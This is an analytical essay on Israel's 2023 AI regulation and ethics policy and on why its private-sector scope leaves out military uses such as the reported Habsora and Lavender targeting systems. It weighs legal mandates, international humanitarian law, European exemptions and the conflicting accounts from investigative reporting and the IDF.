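# Israel's 2023 AI Policy and the Exclusion of Military and Security Uses

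## What the policy covers and how it leaves out defense

In December 2023, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published the country's first policy on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), prepared with the economic-law department of the Ministry of Justice. The policy is guidance for sectoral regulators, the public bodies that each supervise one field of private activity, such as banking, insurance or medical devices. It creates no new law and does not govern AI used by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) or the security services. This limit matters because the IDF reportedly uses two systems, Habsora and Lavender, to recommend buildings and people as targets.

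Some legal texts, including several European ones, explicitly exempt defense or national security. The Israeli policy achieves a similar result less directly, in large part because of its history.

### From Resolution 212 to the published policy

The policy goes back to *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021), an Israeli cabinet decision of 1 August 2021 that was mainly a package for the high-tech industry. One part put the innovation minister in charge of government policy on AI and of a national plan for the field. The cabinet also adopted earlier proposals for a national supercomputing center and for training researchers. The cabinet set aside 550 million shekels for a first phase, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's primer *Israel's New AI Policy*.

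Security officials were more closely involved before Resolution 212 gave the lead to a civilian ministry. In 2018 the National Security Council, a body in the Prime Minister's Office, ran the government's strategic review of AI. It also stayed in contact with a national initiative on intelligent systems. The initiative's hundreds of volunteers included people from the defense establishment, and its final report had "national security" in its title. A year later the Council helped prepare Israel's positions for talks on AI principles at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The innovation ministry describes this earlier work in the 2022 draft of the policy, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("Policy on regulation and ethics in the field of AI in Israel").

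Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then the minister, released the draft for public comment with a letter dated 30 October 2022, though the ministry's later English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the date as 17 November. She attached a professional annex of about a hundred pages, in which officials of the two ministries reviewed existing Israeli law, foreign approaches and the reasons for each proposal. Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues were among those who replied, in an Israel Democracy Institute opinion titled *חוות דעת למשרד המדע בנושא בינה מלאכותית*. They concentrated on the proposed regulatory scheme and chose not to discuss the ethical principles in depth.

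A new Israeli government followed up in February 2023 with Resolution 173, *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, the resolution adopted a national AI program, allowed commitments of up to 500 million shekels through 2026, and required the innovation ministry to set up a knowledge and coordination center.

The new minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the final text on 13 December 2023. *Proactive caution*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts it as Israel's official AI policy from that date, while *Israel*, from the legal-information service DataGuidance, dates its publication to 17 December. In the press release, which the science site Hayadan carried as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Akunis announced that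 he would seek a government decision adopting the policy and directing regulators to follow it. The cabinet had not taken that decision when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer, so the policy then had only the minister's authority.

Leadership of AI policy has since moved toward the Prime Minister's Office. In October 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general with a background in military intelligence, as the first national AI chief, The Jerusalem Post reported. In June 2026, the cabinet approved a plan drawn up in that office, according to *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Strengthen Technological Self-Reliance* (Benson, 2026).

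### The scope clause

The English summary sets out the policy's scope in one short paragraph. According to the first sentence, the policy gives "guidelines and instructions for sectoral regulators" dealing with AI in the private sector. That alone excludes the IDF, which is neither a private business nor a sectoral regulator.

In the next sentence, the ministry concedes that parts of the policy would also suit the public sector, but it leaves a full discussion of the necessary changes out of the document. It does not say here which parts would apply, or to which public bodies.

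The ministry writes that the government's policy on public-sector uses "is being developed separately". The Israel Tech Policy Institute describes a separate government committee preparing recommendations for the public service. In the 2022 draft, the ministry had already announced legal work, led by the Ministry of Justice, to help ministries' lawyers introduce AI into government in line with administrative law. The draft gave ministries, their auxiliary units and government companies as examples of the bodies concerned. It did not mention the army, though the list was open-ended.

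The summary's main text never mentions defense, the military or the security services. The ministry illustrates the uses of AI with autonomous vehicles, medical imaging, credit scoring, securities trading and hiring, and it expects large effects in fields from health and education to agriculture and construction. "Security" appears as a technical property of a system, alongside reliability and robustness. The steering committee proposed for the new coordination center would include officials from the innovation, justice and finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. It would not include the defense ministry or the National Security Council, which had run the 2018 review.

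Financial regulation is an example of the work the ministry had in mind. Israel's inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector included officials from the justice and finance ministries, the banking, insurance and securities supervisors, and the competition authority. The team looked at risks such as discrimination, manipulation and the difficulty of understanding how a system reached its output. The banking, insurance and securities supervisors already had legal powers over the industries they oversaw. The policy depends on regulators like these, and it would need another mechanism to cover a military command.

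The full policy exists only in Hebrew, and a search turned up no copy of the December 2023 text, so it may contain an express defense exclusion that the English summary omits. Indirect evidence suggests it does not. The Israel Tech Policy Institute, whose primer cites details from the full document, criticizes the policy for covering only the private sector and mentions no defense clause. *תחולת הוראות חוק הגנת הפרטיות על מערכות בינה מלאכותית* (2025), draft guidance on privacy law and AI from Israel's Privacy Protection Authority, describes the full policy as a survey of challenges, existing laws and proposed regulation, followed by recommendations. The 2022 draft has the same structure.

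The draft is therefore the best available, though imperfect, guide to the Hebrew text. A client note from the law firm AYR, *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), reports that the final version kept the draft's principles and made "concrete and important additions". The passages where the ministry defines the draft's scope, including the opening of the sixth chapter, which contains the recommendations, do not expressly exclude defense. The draft's stated aim is to lay down how the government will examine whether to set rules for developing and using AI in the private sector, and how to set them.

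The draft does mention security as a goal. In it, the ministry cites the country's long-term "technological and security" strength as one reason to keep the high-tech industry in the lead. When Akunis presented the final version, he included security in his list of fields that AI was improving. The officials treated security as something the policy would help, but they gave no regulator the job of supervising security uses of AI.

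### Where the civilian limit comes from

One of the two legal reasons for this scope is the wording of the minister's mandate. Resolution 212, as the ministry quotes it in the 2022 draft, lists regulation, information and data policy, ethics, civilian international cooperation, adoption in the civilian public sector, and "additional matters". Another passage has the minister represent Israel in civilian international forums.

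No sentence in the mandate explicitly excludes military uses. The word "civilian" qualifies the international cooperation and the public sector but not "regulation" or "ethics", and the reference to additional matters leaves the list open. A minister who wanted to write ethical principles for every use of AI in the country, including military uses, could have pointed to the unqualified word "ethics". A defense ministry that objected could have answered that a mandate with so many civilian markers was never meant to cover the army. The second reading is more natural, but it is an inference from the whole passage.

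The text is firmer on the public sector. It makes the minister responsible for AI adoption in the "civilian public sector", a phrase Resolution 173 repeats. If the separate track promised in the scope clause follows the wording of the two resolutions, the IDF is outside the policy because it is not private and outside the companion policy because it is not civilian. The draft's summary and scope passages do not explain the exclusion this way.

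In explaining when the state should intervene, the policy also defines regulation as binding and enforceable rules meant to govern economic or social activity by private parties. The definition comes from section 3 of the Regulation Principles Law, a 2021 statute that does not concern AI. *חוק עקרונות האסדרה*, an article by Roitman and Kariv-Teitelbaum on the law's background and content, describes it as the statute that wrote the principles of "better regulation" into Israeli legislation, with mandatory procedures for making new rules and reviewing old ones. The government's bill, the Knesset's *חוק יסודות האסדרה* (2021), stated the purpose as regulation that serves a public interest or a basic right while removing excess burden. Roitman headed the regulation team in the justice ministry's legal-counsel department and followed the work on the AI draft closely, which may be why the draft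 used this definition.

Under that definition, an army's use of AI could hardly count as a subject for regulation. An order that tells intelligence officers how to check a recommended target may be binding, and commanders may enforce it, but it does not govern private economic or social activity. The draft's test for intervention is also a poor fit for military use. A regulator should consider intervening mainly where a market fails, or where rights and public interests are at risk and market forces do not protect them adequately, and it should weigh the cost of acting against the harm. These criteria suit an insurer that prices policies by algorithm, but not a military operation, which is already subject to different tests under the law of armed conflict.

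Falling outside the policy does not exempt a use of AI from the law. The policy starts from the position that the general legal system, private and public, applies to AI as it does to any other activity.

### Six principles that bind nobody

The definition of regulation explains only half of the document, because the policy also contains a set of ethical principles, and these are worded for AI in general. The ministry adapted them from the OECD's principles of 2019. In the English summary they come to this:

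1. Trustworthy AI should serve growth, sustainable development, social well-being and Israeli leadership in innovation.
2. People who develop and use AI should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, and human dignity and privacy in particular.
3. They should take account of the risk of bias and discrimination against individuals or groups, while remembering that AI can also promote equality.
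4. Where it is possible and appropriate, people should know that they are dealing with an AI system or that one is helping to decide something about them, and should receive an explanation they can understand.
5. Suitable measures, in line with accepted professional standards of risk management, should reduce safety and cyber risks throughout a system's life.
6. Developers, operators and users should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for putting the other principles into practice.

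The Israel Tech Policy Institute says some of these are closer to goals than to ethical principles, and gives the first as an example. Others would raise hard questions if applied to a targeting system. Read literally, the fourth would require an army to notify the people it is assessing, which no army will do. The second and sixth apply to military use far more easily.

None of the six principles has legal force. The ministry states in the English summary that they do not bind regulators or organizations and should not serve as a tool for legal interpretation, so a court should not use them to settle the meaning of a statute. The draft states more explicitly that they do not oblige private or public bodies to do anything or refrain from anything. They are considerations to bear in mind when building a system or writing a rule. The ministry prefers this kind of soft regulation, which includes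 non-binding tools such as voluntary standards and self-regulation, wherever it is workable.

The exclusion of the military therefore had less legal effect than it might seem. Even if the ministry had extended the six principles to the IDF word for word, it would have given officers no new duties and courts no new standard. The exclusion matters more for the policy's practical steps. The ministry wanted regulators to map how the bodies under them use AI and what risks arise, to meet in a common forum, and to discuss gaps with academics and civil society groups. It also identified human oversight as one of seven challenges, asking when a person must be involved and how to divide responsibility between person and machine. The policy sets up no comparable exercise for military decision-support systems, software that makes recommendations to a person who formally decides.

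### Carve-out, limited mandate or silence

Commentators do not always distinguish between the different meanings of "exclusion." One meaning is an express carve-out, a clause that names defense or national security and removes it from a text that would otherwise cover it. Neither the main text of the English summary nor the scope passages of the draft contain such a clause. Writers who say the policy "exempts" the military are therefore describing its effect rather than its wording.

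Another possible explanation is that the ministry covered only what it had been asked to handle. The texts partly support this. The mandate is plainly civilian where it deals with the public sector and international work, and the borrowed definition limits regulation to private activity. But the mandate sets no clear civilian limit for the ethical principles, so the ministry itself chose to limit those to the private sector.

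The summary does not mention defense itself, and it contains no reason for the omission or reference to whoever handles defense instead. The omission is weak evidence of intention, since officials could have deliberately stayed out of the army's business or could equally never have thought the question was theirs.

The difference matters for private companies that work for the military. A national-security exemption normally depends on the purpose of the activity, so it also exempts software that a company builds for an army. The Israeli scope clause depends on who is acting. A private firm that develops a targeting tool belongs to the private sector, so on a literal reading the policy covers its work, although it names no regulator to oversee that work. The clause also does not distinguish between civilian and military sales of dual-use products, such as an image-recognition system that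 a firm might sell to both a hospital and an intelligence unit.

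## The case for a civilian-only policy

The ministry gave no reason for excluding defense, so anyone arguing for the exclusion has to rely on Israel's laws, its officials' statements to other audiences about military AI, and the work of outside lawyers.

### Authority over the army

The simplest defense of the policy is that the innovation ministry had no power to write rules for the IDF, an inference from Israeli law and the civilian wording of Resolution 212. Under the Basic Law on the military, the army is subject to the government, and the defense minister is in charge of it on the government's behalf. An innovation minister who issued instructions on targeting would therefore be directing another minister's subordinates.

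Sectoral regulators would also lack the knowledge to oversee military uses of AI. A banking supervisor can ask a lender why its model turns down applicants from one town, demand the records and impose a penalty, but it cannot judge whether an apartment building contains a command post and has no access to the intelligence that might settle the question. A medical-device regulator knows how to assess the error rate of a scan, but health officials are not trained to weigh the military advantage a commander expects from an attack, which partly determines how much harm the law tolerates.

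This explains why the innovation ministry did not write rules for the army, but not why the cabinet gave no other body the job of publishing some. Israel had already tried a broader approach. The prime minister had put two security figures in charge of the 2018 national initiative on intelligent systems: Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general, and Eviatar Matania, the founding head of the National Cyber Directorate. Its experts formed 15 working groups, including one on ethics and regulation. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), a paper for a Council of Europe committee, lists security first among the ethical challenges of AI. It also describes six ethical principles and a tool for matching the type of regulation to the risk of an activity. A single process reporting to the prime minister could therefore cover both security and ethics.

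Still, a concern with national security is different from a plan to regulate the army. The government also never adopted the initiative's proposals. Ben-Israel and colleagues, who wrote in a personal capacity, list health care and transportation among the first sectors where the government was promoting AI. The initiative weakens the argument that a national AI plan must be civilian, but it produced no rules for military AI that the ministry could have used.

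### The law that already governs military AI

A stronger argument is that a separate body of law already governs the IDF's use of AI. Israeli officials have said so at the United Nations, though not in the AI policy. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel listed compliance with international law among the basic principles for military AI, along with "a responsible chain of human command and control". Israel had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, adopted in December 2024, which affirms that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

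The main body of law here is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It imposes the same duties on an attacker whether or not software helped to find the target:

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time.
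- *Proportionality.* An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions.* Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target proves to be unlawful.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules in detail. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the core duties bind Israel as customary law.

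The people who receive a decision-support system's recommendations bear the legal duties. Mimran and Dahan, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, note that the law judges an attack by the standard of a reasonable military commander, meaning a human one. They see no current legal justification for a system that targets people without human involvement.

The army has its own procedures for applying this law. In a public account of Habsora and Lavender, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes a standing procedure that binds all its intelligence officers. A trained analyst must identify each target and independently examine the basis for any suggestion from Habsora. An authorized intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike, and each strike needs its own assessment of expected civilian harm. No one may rely on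 either system alone to designate a target. The IDF has not published the procedure. Its summary defines a military objective by the object's contribution to military action but omits the second requirement, a definite military advantage, and mentions military advantage only later, in the assessment of each strike.

The Military Advocate General, who heads the corps of military lawyers, is responsible for legal oversight inside the army. The office advises commanders and decides whether to open criminal investigations against soldiers. On legal questions, the Advocate General is subject to the Attorney General's guidance and does not take orders from the chief of staff. Ynetnews' *'International defenders'* describes the Advocate General and the Attorney General's deputies advising on decisions during the Gaza war, with High Court of Justice rulings among the constraints. Legal advisers sit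 in what Mimran and Dahan call the target room, where they and other specialists review proposed targets and sometimes reject them.

Israel also reviews new weapons before it adopts them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires its members to conduct such reviews, does not bind Israel. But Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told a UN meeting on Israel's behalf that binding IDF directives impose a similar duty. Before the army formally approves a project, a military lawyer must ask whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether its design would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts it. The lawyer can require limits on use, which commanders then write into operational directives. The review covers planned and normal uses, so the lawyer need not anticipate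 misuse.

It is less clear whether this process covers software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Mimran and Dahan argue that it should, because "means of warfare" includes equipment that facilitates military operations, and they name Habsora and Lavender as examples. Israel's 2025 submission supports this reading, since it recommends legal reviews for "military AI capabilities", a broader category than weapons. The IDF's account of the two systems does not mention such a review.

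The courts are the last part of this legal framework. In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on targeted killings in a case brought by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel. It neither banned the practice nor approved it in general, but required the army to justify each killing on its own facts. The army must have well-founded, carefully verified information about the person's identity and activities. It may not kill someone it could reasonably arrest. Expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and an independent investigation must follow each killing.

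These conditions bear on systems such as Lavender, which reportedly marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups. A score or a place on a list could not by itself meet the requirement for verified information about a particular person. The court also treated militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, a period that can cover a whole chain of attacks by an active member. Software that predicts membership fits the IDF's current procedure much better than it fits the court's test. As the army summarizes it, that procedure allows strikes on people the army has identified as members of an organized armed group, whether or not they are taking part in hostilities.

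Even where law governs a military decision, people may not apply it well with a machine's help. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-support systems can erode the judgment people need to comply with the law. People tend to defer to automated output, often cannot see how the system reached it, and may accept a probability where the law requires an assessment of the facts. Mimran and Dahan, who are more sympathetic to the army's position, also doubt that officers can easily resist the tendency to defer in intense fighting. They want another authority to give separate approval in every case.

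In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Gerald Mako finds a related weakness in three families of Israeli loitering munitions, weapons with autonomous functions that circle an area before they strike. Their main safeguards are live sensor feeds, operator supervision and the ability to abort. The public descriptions show no fixed technical limits that would enforce distinction or proportionality if the operator were overloaded or lost the data link. Mako concludes that compliance depends mostly on the operator. He examines weapons rather than intelligence software, but the IDF's defense of Habsora and Lavender also depends on human judgment.

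Existing law therefore regulates military AI, but it does not provide the kind of AI-specific guidance that the 2023 policy offers civilian regulators. If the IDF has such guidance, it is in internal rules that outsiders cannot read.

### What the European texts exclude

Excluding defense also followed common practice. The 2022 draft recommends keeping Israeli regulation as close as possible to that of developed countries and international organizations, and the main European texts leave defense out.

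Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company is involved. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the preamble, the Act covers systems that serve both civilian and military purposes, as well as military systems later used for law enforcement. The preamble also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, which is close to the Israeli argument from existing law.

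The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and Israel signed that day. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. It also lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

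Israeli officials knew about these limits when they wrote the draft. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology described the EU's proposed law as meant for most civilian uses of AI. It noted that the Council of Europe deals with government uses of technology except in matters of national defense, and cited the article of the Council's founding statute for this exception. In another footnote, it explained that the Council's recommendations for an AI treaty therefore did not extend to defense. Israel was an observer in the drafting of that treaty. The ministry reported these exclusions as facts about foreign law and did not give them as a reason for its own policy's scope, so their influence on that policy is only a reasonable inference.

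The Council of Europe left defense out of its AI convention because its statute gives it no role there, and the EU's treaties reserve national security to the member states. Israel's cabinet has no such limit, since the army answers to it. The European texts show that a civilian AI law can reasonably exclude defense, but they give no reason for a national government to exclude it from all its AI rules.

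Critics of Israel's signature object to the exemption itself. In *Licence to abuse?* (2024), published by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, Andreas Krieg of King's College London predicts that Israel will not apply the treaty to any military operation it conducts in the name of national security. Mona Shtaya of Digital Action, which campaigns against digital threats to human rights, calls it "profoundly ironic" that Israel has joined a treaty on AI while using the technology to target Palestinians. In March 2024, Digital Action and dozens of other organizations had urged the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for defense and national security.

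The critics are right that the treaty's defense exclusion completely covers military targeting. Their case is less clear for surveillance, such as the facial recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron that TRT World also describes. If Israel classified those cameras as a national-security matter and not as defense, it would still be expected under the treaty to respect human rights law when using them. Krieg doubts that Israel would apply the treaty's principles to the occupation at all. Israel has signed the treaty but would also have to ratify it to be bound by it.

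### Separate rules for the military

Some governments that keep defense out of their civilian AI rules publish separate rules for military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, issued principles for military AI in 2022. The best-known text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines that aim to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

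The directive is now under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The update was due in early September and was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so the January 2023 text is the last confirmed version.

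A military that writes its own rules can also loosen them. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a new version of the directive sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would put the directive's standard on human judgment into law. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which goes further than the directive's standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

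Israel appears to have published no equivalent. The closest documents are Yaron's 2016 statement, which the IDF lists among its published legal positions, and the IDF's account of Habsora and Lavender. Both describe internal rules without reproducing them. Israel has also endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military AI, but it is not binding.

A copy of the American directive might not have covered the Israeli systems either, because that directive concerns weapons. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. An Israeli directive would have to explicitly include decision-support systems to cover Habsora and Lavender.

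### Secrecy and operational freedom

The last reason is that public rules could help an enemy or slow the army down. Neither the ministry nor the IDF has given this as the reason for the policy's scope, but it fits Israel's statements elsewhere. In remarks to the UN on autonomous weapons in 2024, Israel called for balancing military necessity and humanitarian considerations. In its 2025 submission, it asked for an incremental approach that respects states' security needs and warned against stigmatizing technologies that might improve compliance with the law.

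If the IDF had to map its uses of AI and discuss them with outsiders, as civilian regulators are meant to do, it could reveal which communications it intercepts or which patterns of behavior attract its attention, and armed groups could change their habits. The IDF says it faces tens of thousands of militants who hide among civilians, and that it needs AI tools to handle the volume of intelligence. A rule that required outside approval for every software update could leave analysts working with old data during a war.

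Secrecy justifies withholding sources, thresholds and technical details, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold general rules, such as who must approve a target or what testing a system needs before use. The United States publishes such rules for its weapons. Israel also has ways to supervise secret activity. For example, the State Comptroller audits the defense establishment, and the public versions of those audits leave out sensitive findings.

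The IDF has shown that it can disclose some information about Habsora, even during a war. On 10 December 2023, three days before the innovation minister endorsed the AI policy, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) wrote to the army's chief legal officer about the system and filed a freedom-of-information request. The IDF answered with a general description of its approval process. According to Mimran and Dahan, it has also said that Habsora shows analysts the information behind each recommendation in a form they can understand and check. But the army alone chose what to disclose, and outsiders have no published standard against which to check its answers.

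## The targeting systems and the case that a gap was left

Most of what the public knows about the IDF's use of Habsora and Lavender comes from two investigations by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Both investigations relied on anonymous intelligence officers, and the IDF disputes much of what the officers said. No independent investigator is known to have examined either system.

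### Habsora and the pace of targeting

+972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’* on 30 November 2023, citing seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said Habsora processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and in real time recommends sites to bomb, including the private homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. A former officer said that a person would look over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A source from the army's target-production unit described working through a checklist, under pressure to produce as many targets as possible.

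Five sources said that the file on each home also includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Commanders could then set a ceiling on that number. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target on file if they expected the attack to kill five civilians or fewer. People chose those ceilings, which would work the same way whether an analyst or a program had proposed the house.

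The article gives neither an error rate for Habsora nor the number of strikes that followed its recommendations. Its evidence is strongest on speed, where it can cite the army itself. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the army's AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation in Gaza, up from 50 a year in the past. On 2 November 2023 the IDF Spokesperson said that Habsora used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". The army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. A larger war would have raised the pace anyway, so these figures do not show how much of the increase came from software.

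Later accounts sometimes attribute more to Habsora than the article did. Human Rights Watch, in a question-and-answer analysis of four Israeli military tools, lists tunnels and "power targets" among Habsora's outputs. Power targets are high-rises and public buildings that the army reportedly bombs to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The original article used these categories to describe Israeli air strikes in general and explicitly linked Habsora only to homes.

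### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) followed on 3 April. Its six sources, also anonymous, were intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The magazine shared their accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so The Guardian's report of the same day, *‘The machine did it coldly’* by McKernan and Davies (2024), is not independent confirmation.

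The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army gave the software information about known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, and it learned which features they shared and searched for those features in everyone else. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features a similar machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

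Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target, and they lowered it when targets ran short. The number of people Lavender marked changed with this threshold and, according to a senior officer identified as B., peaked at 37,000. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. The 37,000 figure does not show how many people were attacked. It is higher than the roughly 30,000 members that Israel attributed to Hamas in Gaza, according to the Habsora article, but Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad.

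The reported error rate came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. According to the sources, the army then allowed officers to act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At the peak number of people marked, a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people marked in error. The Lieber Institute warns on this basis that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

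That calculation assumes a constant error rate, which is unlikely. A lower threshold brings in people who look less like known militants, so a larger share of them will probably be civilians. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, the true share of civilians was above 10 percent.

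The sources said the only human check before a strike on a suspected junior militant's home was whether the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a software error. The check could not catch a man Lavender had marked wrongly, such as a relative using a militant's old phone. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear a voice, and had "zero added value as a human". Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, then alerted officers when the person came home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

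The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. The army reportedly approved wide reliance on Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only after ground troops entered Gaza. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. Not all of the officers opposed the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

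### The IDF's answer

The IDF maintains that its rules forbid what the officers described, since an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said that it weighs expected civilian harm for each target individually, which contradicts the reports of a fixed allowance. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

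In its later public account, the IDF also says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that both tools make analysts less prone to error. The Jerusalem Post quotes another army statement that such tools have, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". The IDF gives no error rate or other figure that would let outsiders test these claims in either its statement to The Guardian or the later account.

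Some analysts think much of both accounts could be true. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the IDF correctly describes what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. He calculates from army announcements that the IDF struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. He doubts that so few people could have reviewed the targets diligently.

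The pace may have been slower, since +972 Magazine cites an army count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 22 an hour. Elliott also accepts that the army had probably validated some sites before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply below the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that anonymous sources call for more caution. He is right that a shortage of lawyers would not prove the strikes were unlawful. But the numbers make it harder to believe that the IDF examined every target as thoroughly as it describes.

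Noah Sylvia reaches a similar judgment in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defense research institute. He writes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the sheer number of targets supports the view that people were not thoroughly analyzing each one. RUSI's earlier article on Habsora, *Israel's Targeting AI*, had urged caution about both the capabilities and the role of Israel's military AI. Sylvia says the later reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

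The two sides' accounts are hardest to reconcile on prediction. The IDF says it does not use software that estimates whether a person is a militant, but in February 2023 the officer in charge of Unit 8200's AI work described such a tool in a lecture. He said it was for "finding new terrorists", and the IDF had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabeled learning, in which software starts with a group of known cases and searches a much larger group of people whose status is unknown for those who resemble them. The officer did not call the tool Lavender, and Human Rights Watch says only that it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. His lecture is the best evidence against the IDF's account because it does not depend on anonymous sources.

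### What officials could have known

The draft of 30 October 2022 already contained the private-sector limit, thirteen months before the Habsora article and seventeen months before the Lavender one, so officials did not devise it in response to either. The final policy could not have taken the Lavender reporting into account.

Officials had time to read about Habsora, since the article came out 13 days before the innovation minister endorsed the final text. On 14 December, the day after his endorsement, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that critics considered the system unproven at best. The ministry published the policy with its scope unchanged. Two weeks was little time to rewrite a document that had taken more than a year, so the unchanged scope is weak evidence that officials considered the controversy and chose to ignore it.

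The government had known about military targeting software for much longer. The IDF says it first used Habsora operationally in 2021. Another system, Fire Factory, which analyzes data to plan air strikes quickly, was also first used in combat during that year's operations in Gaza, according to IEMed (2025). The fighting took place in May, so Israel had already used AI in combat when the cabinet gave the innovation ministry the lead on AI policy in August, although the public knew few details.

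### The argument, step by step

The case that the policy left a gap is based on the reporting on these systems and the policy's civilian scope. According to this argument, state security uses cause the gravest harms from AI in Israel and most need rules, but neither the national policy nor any other public rules written for AI cover them.

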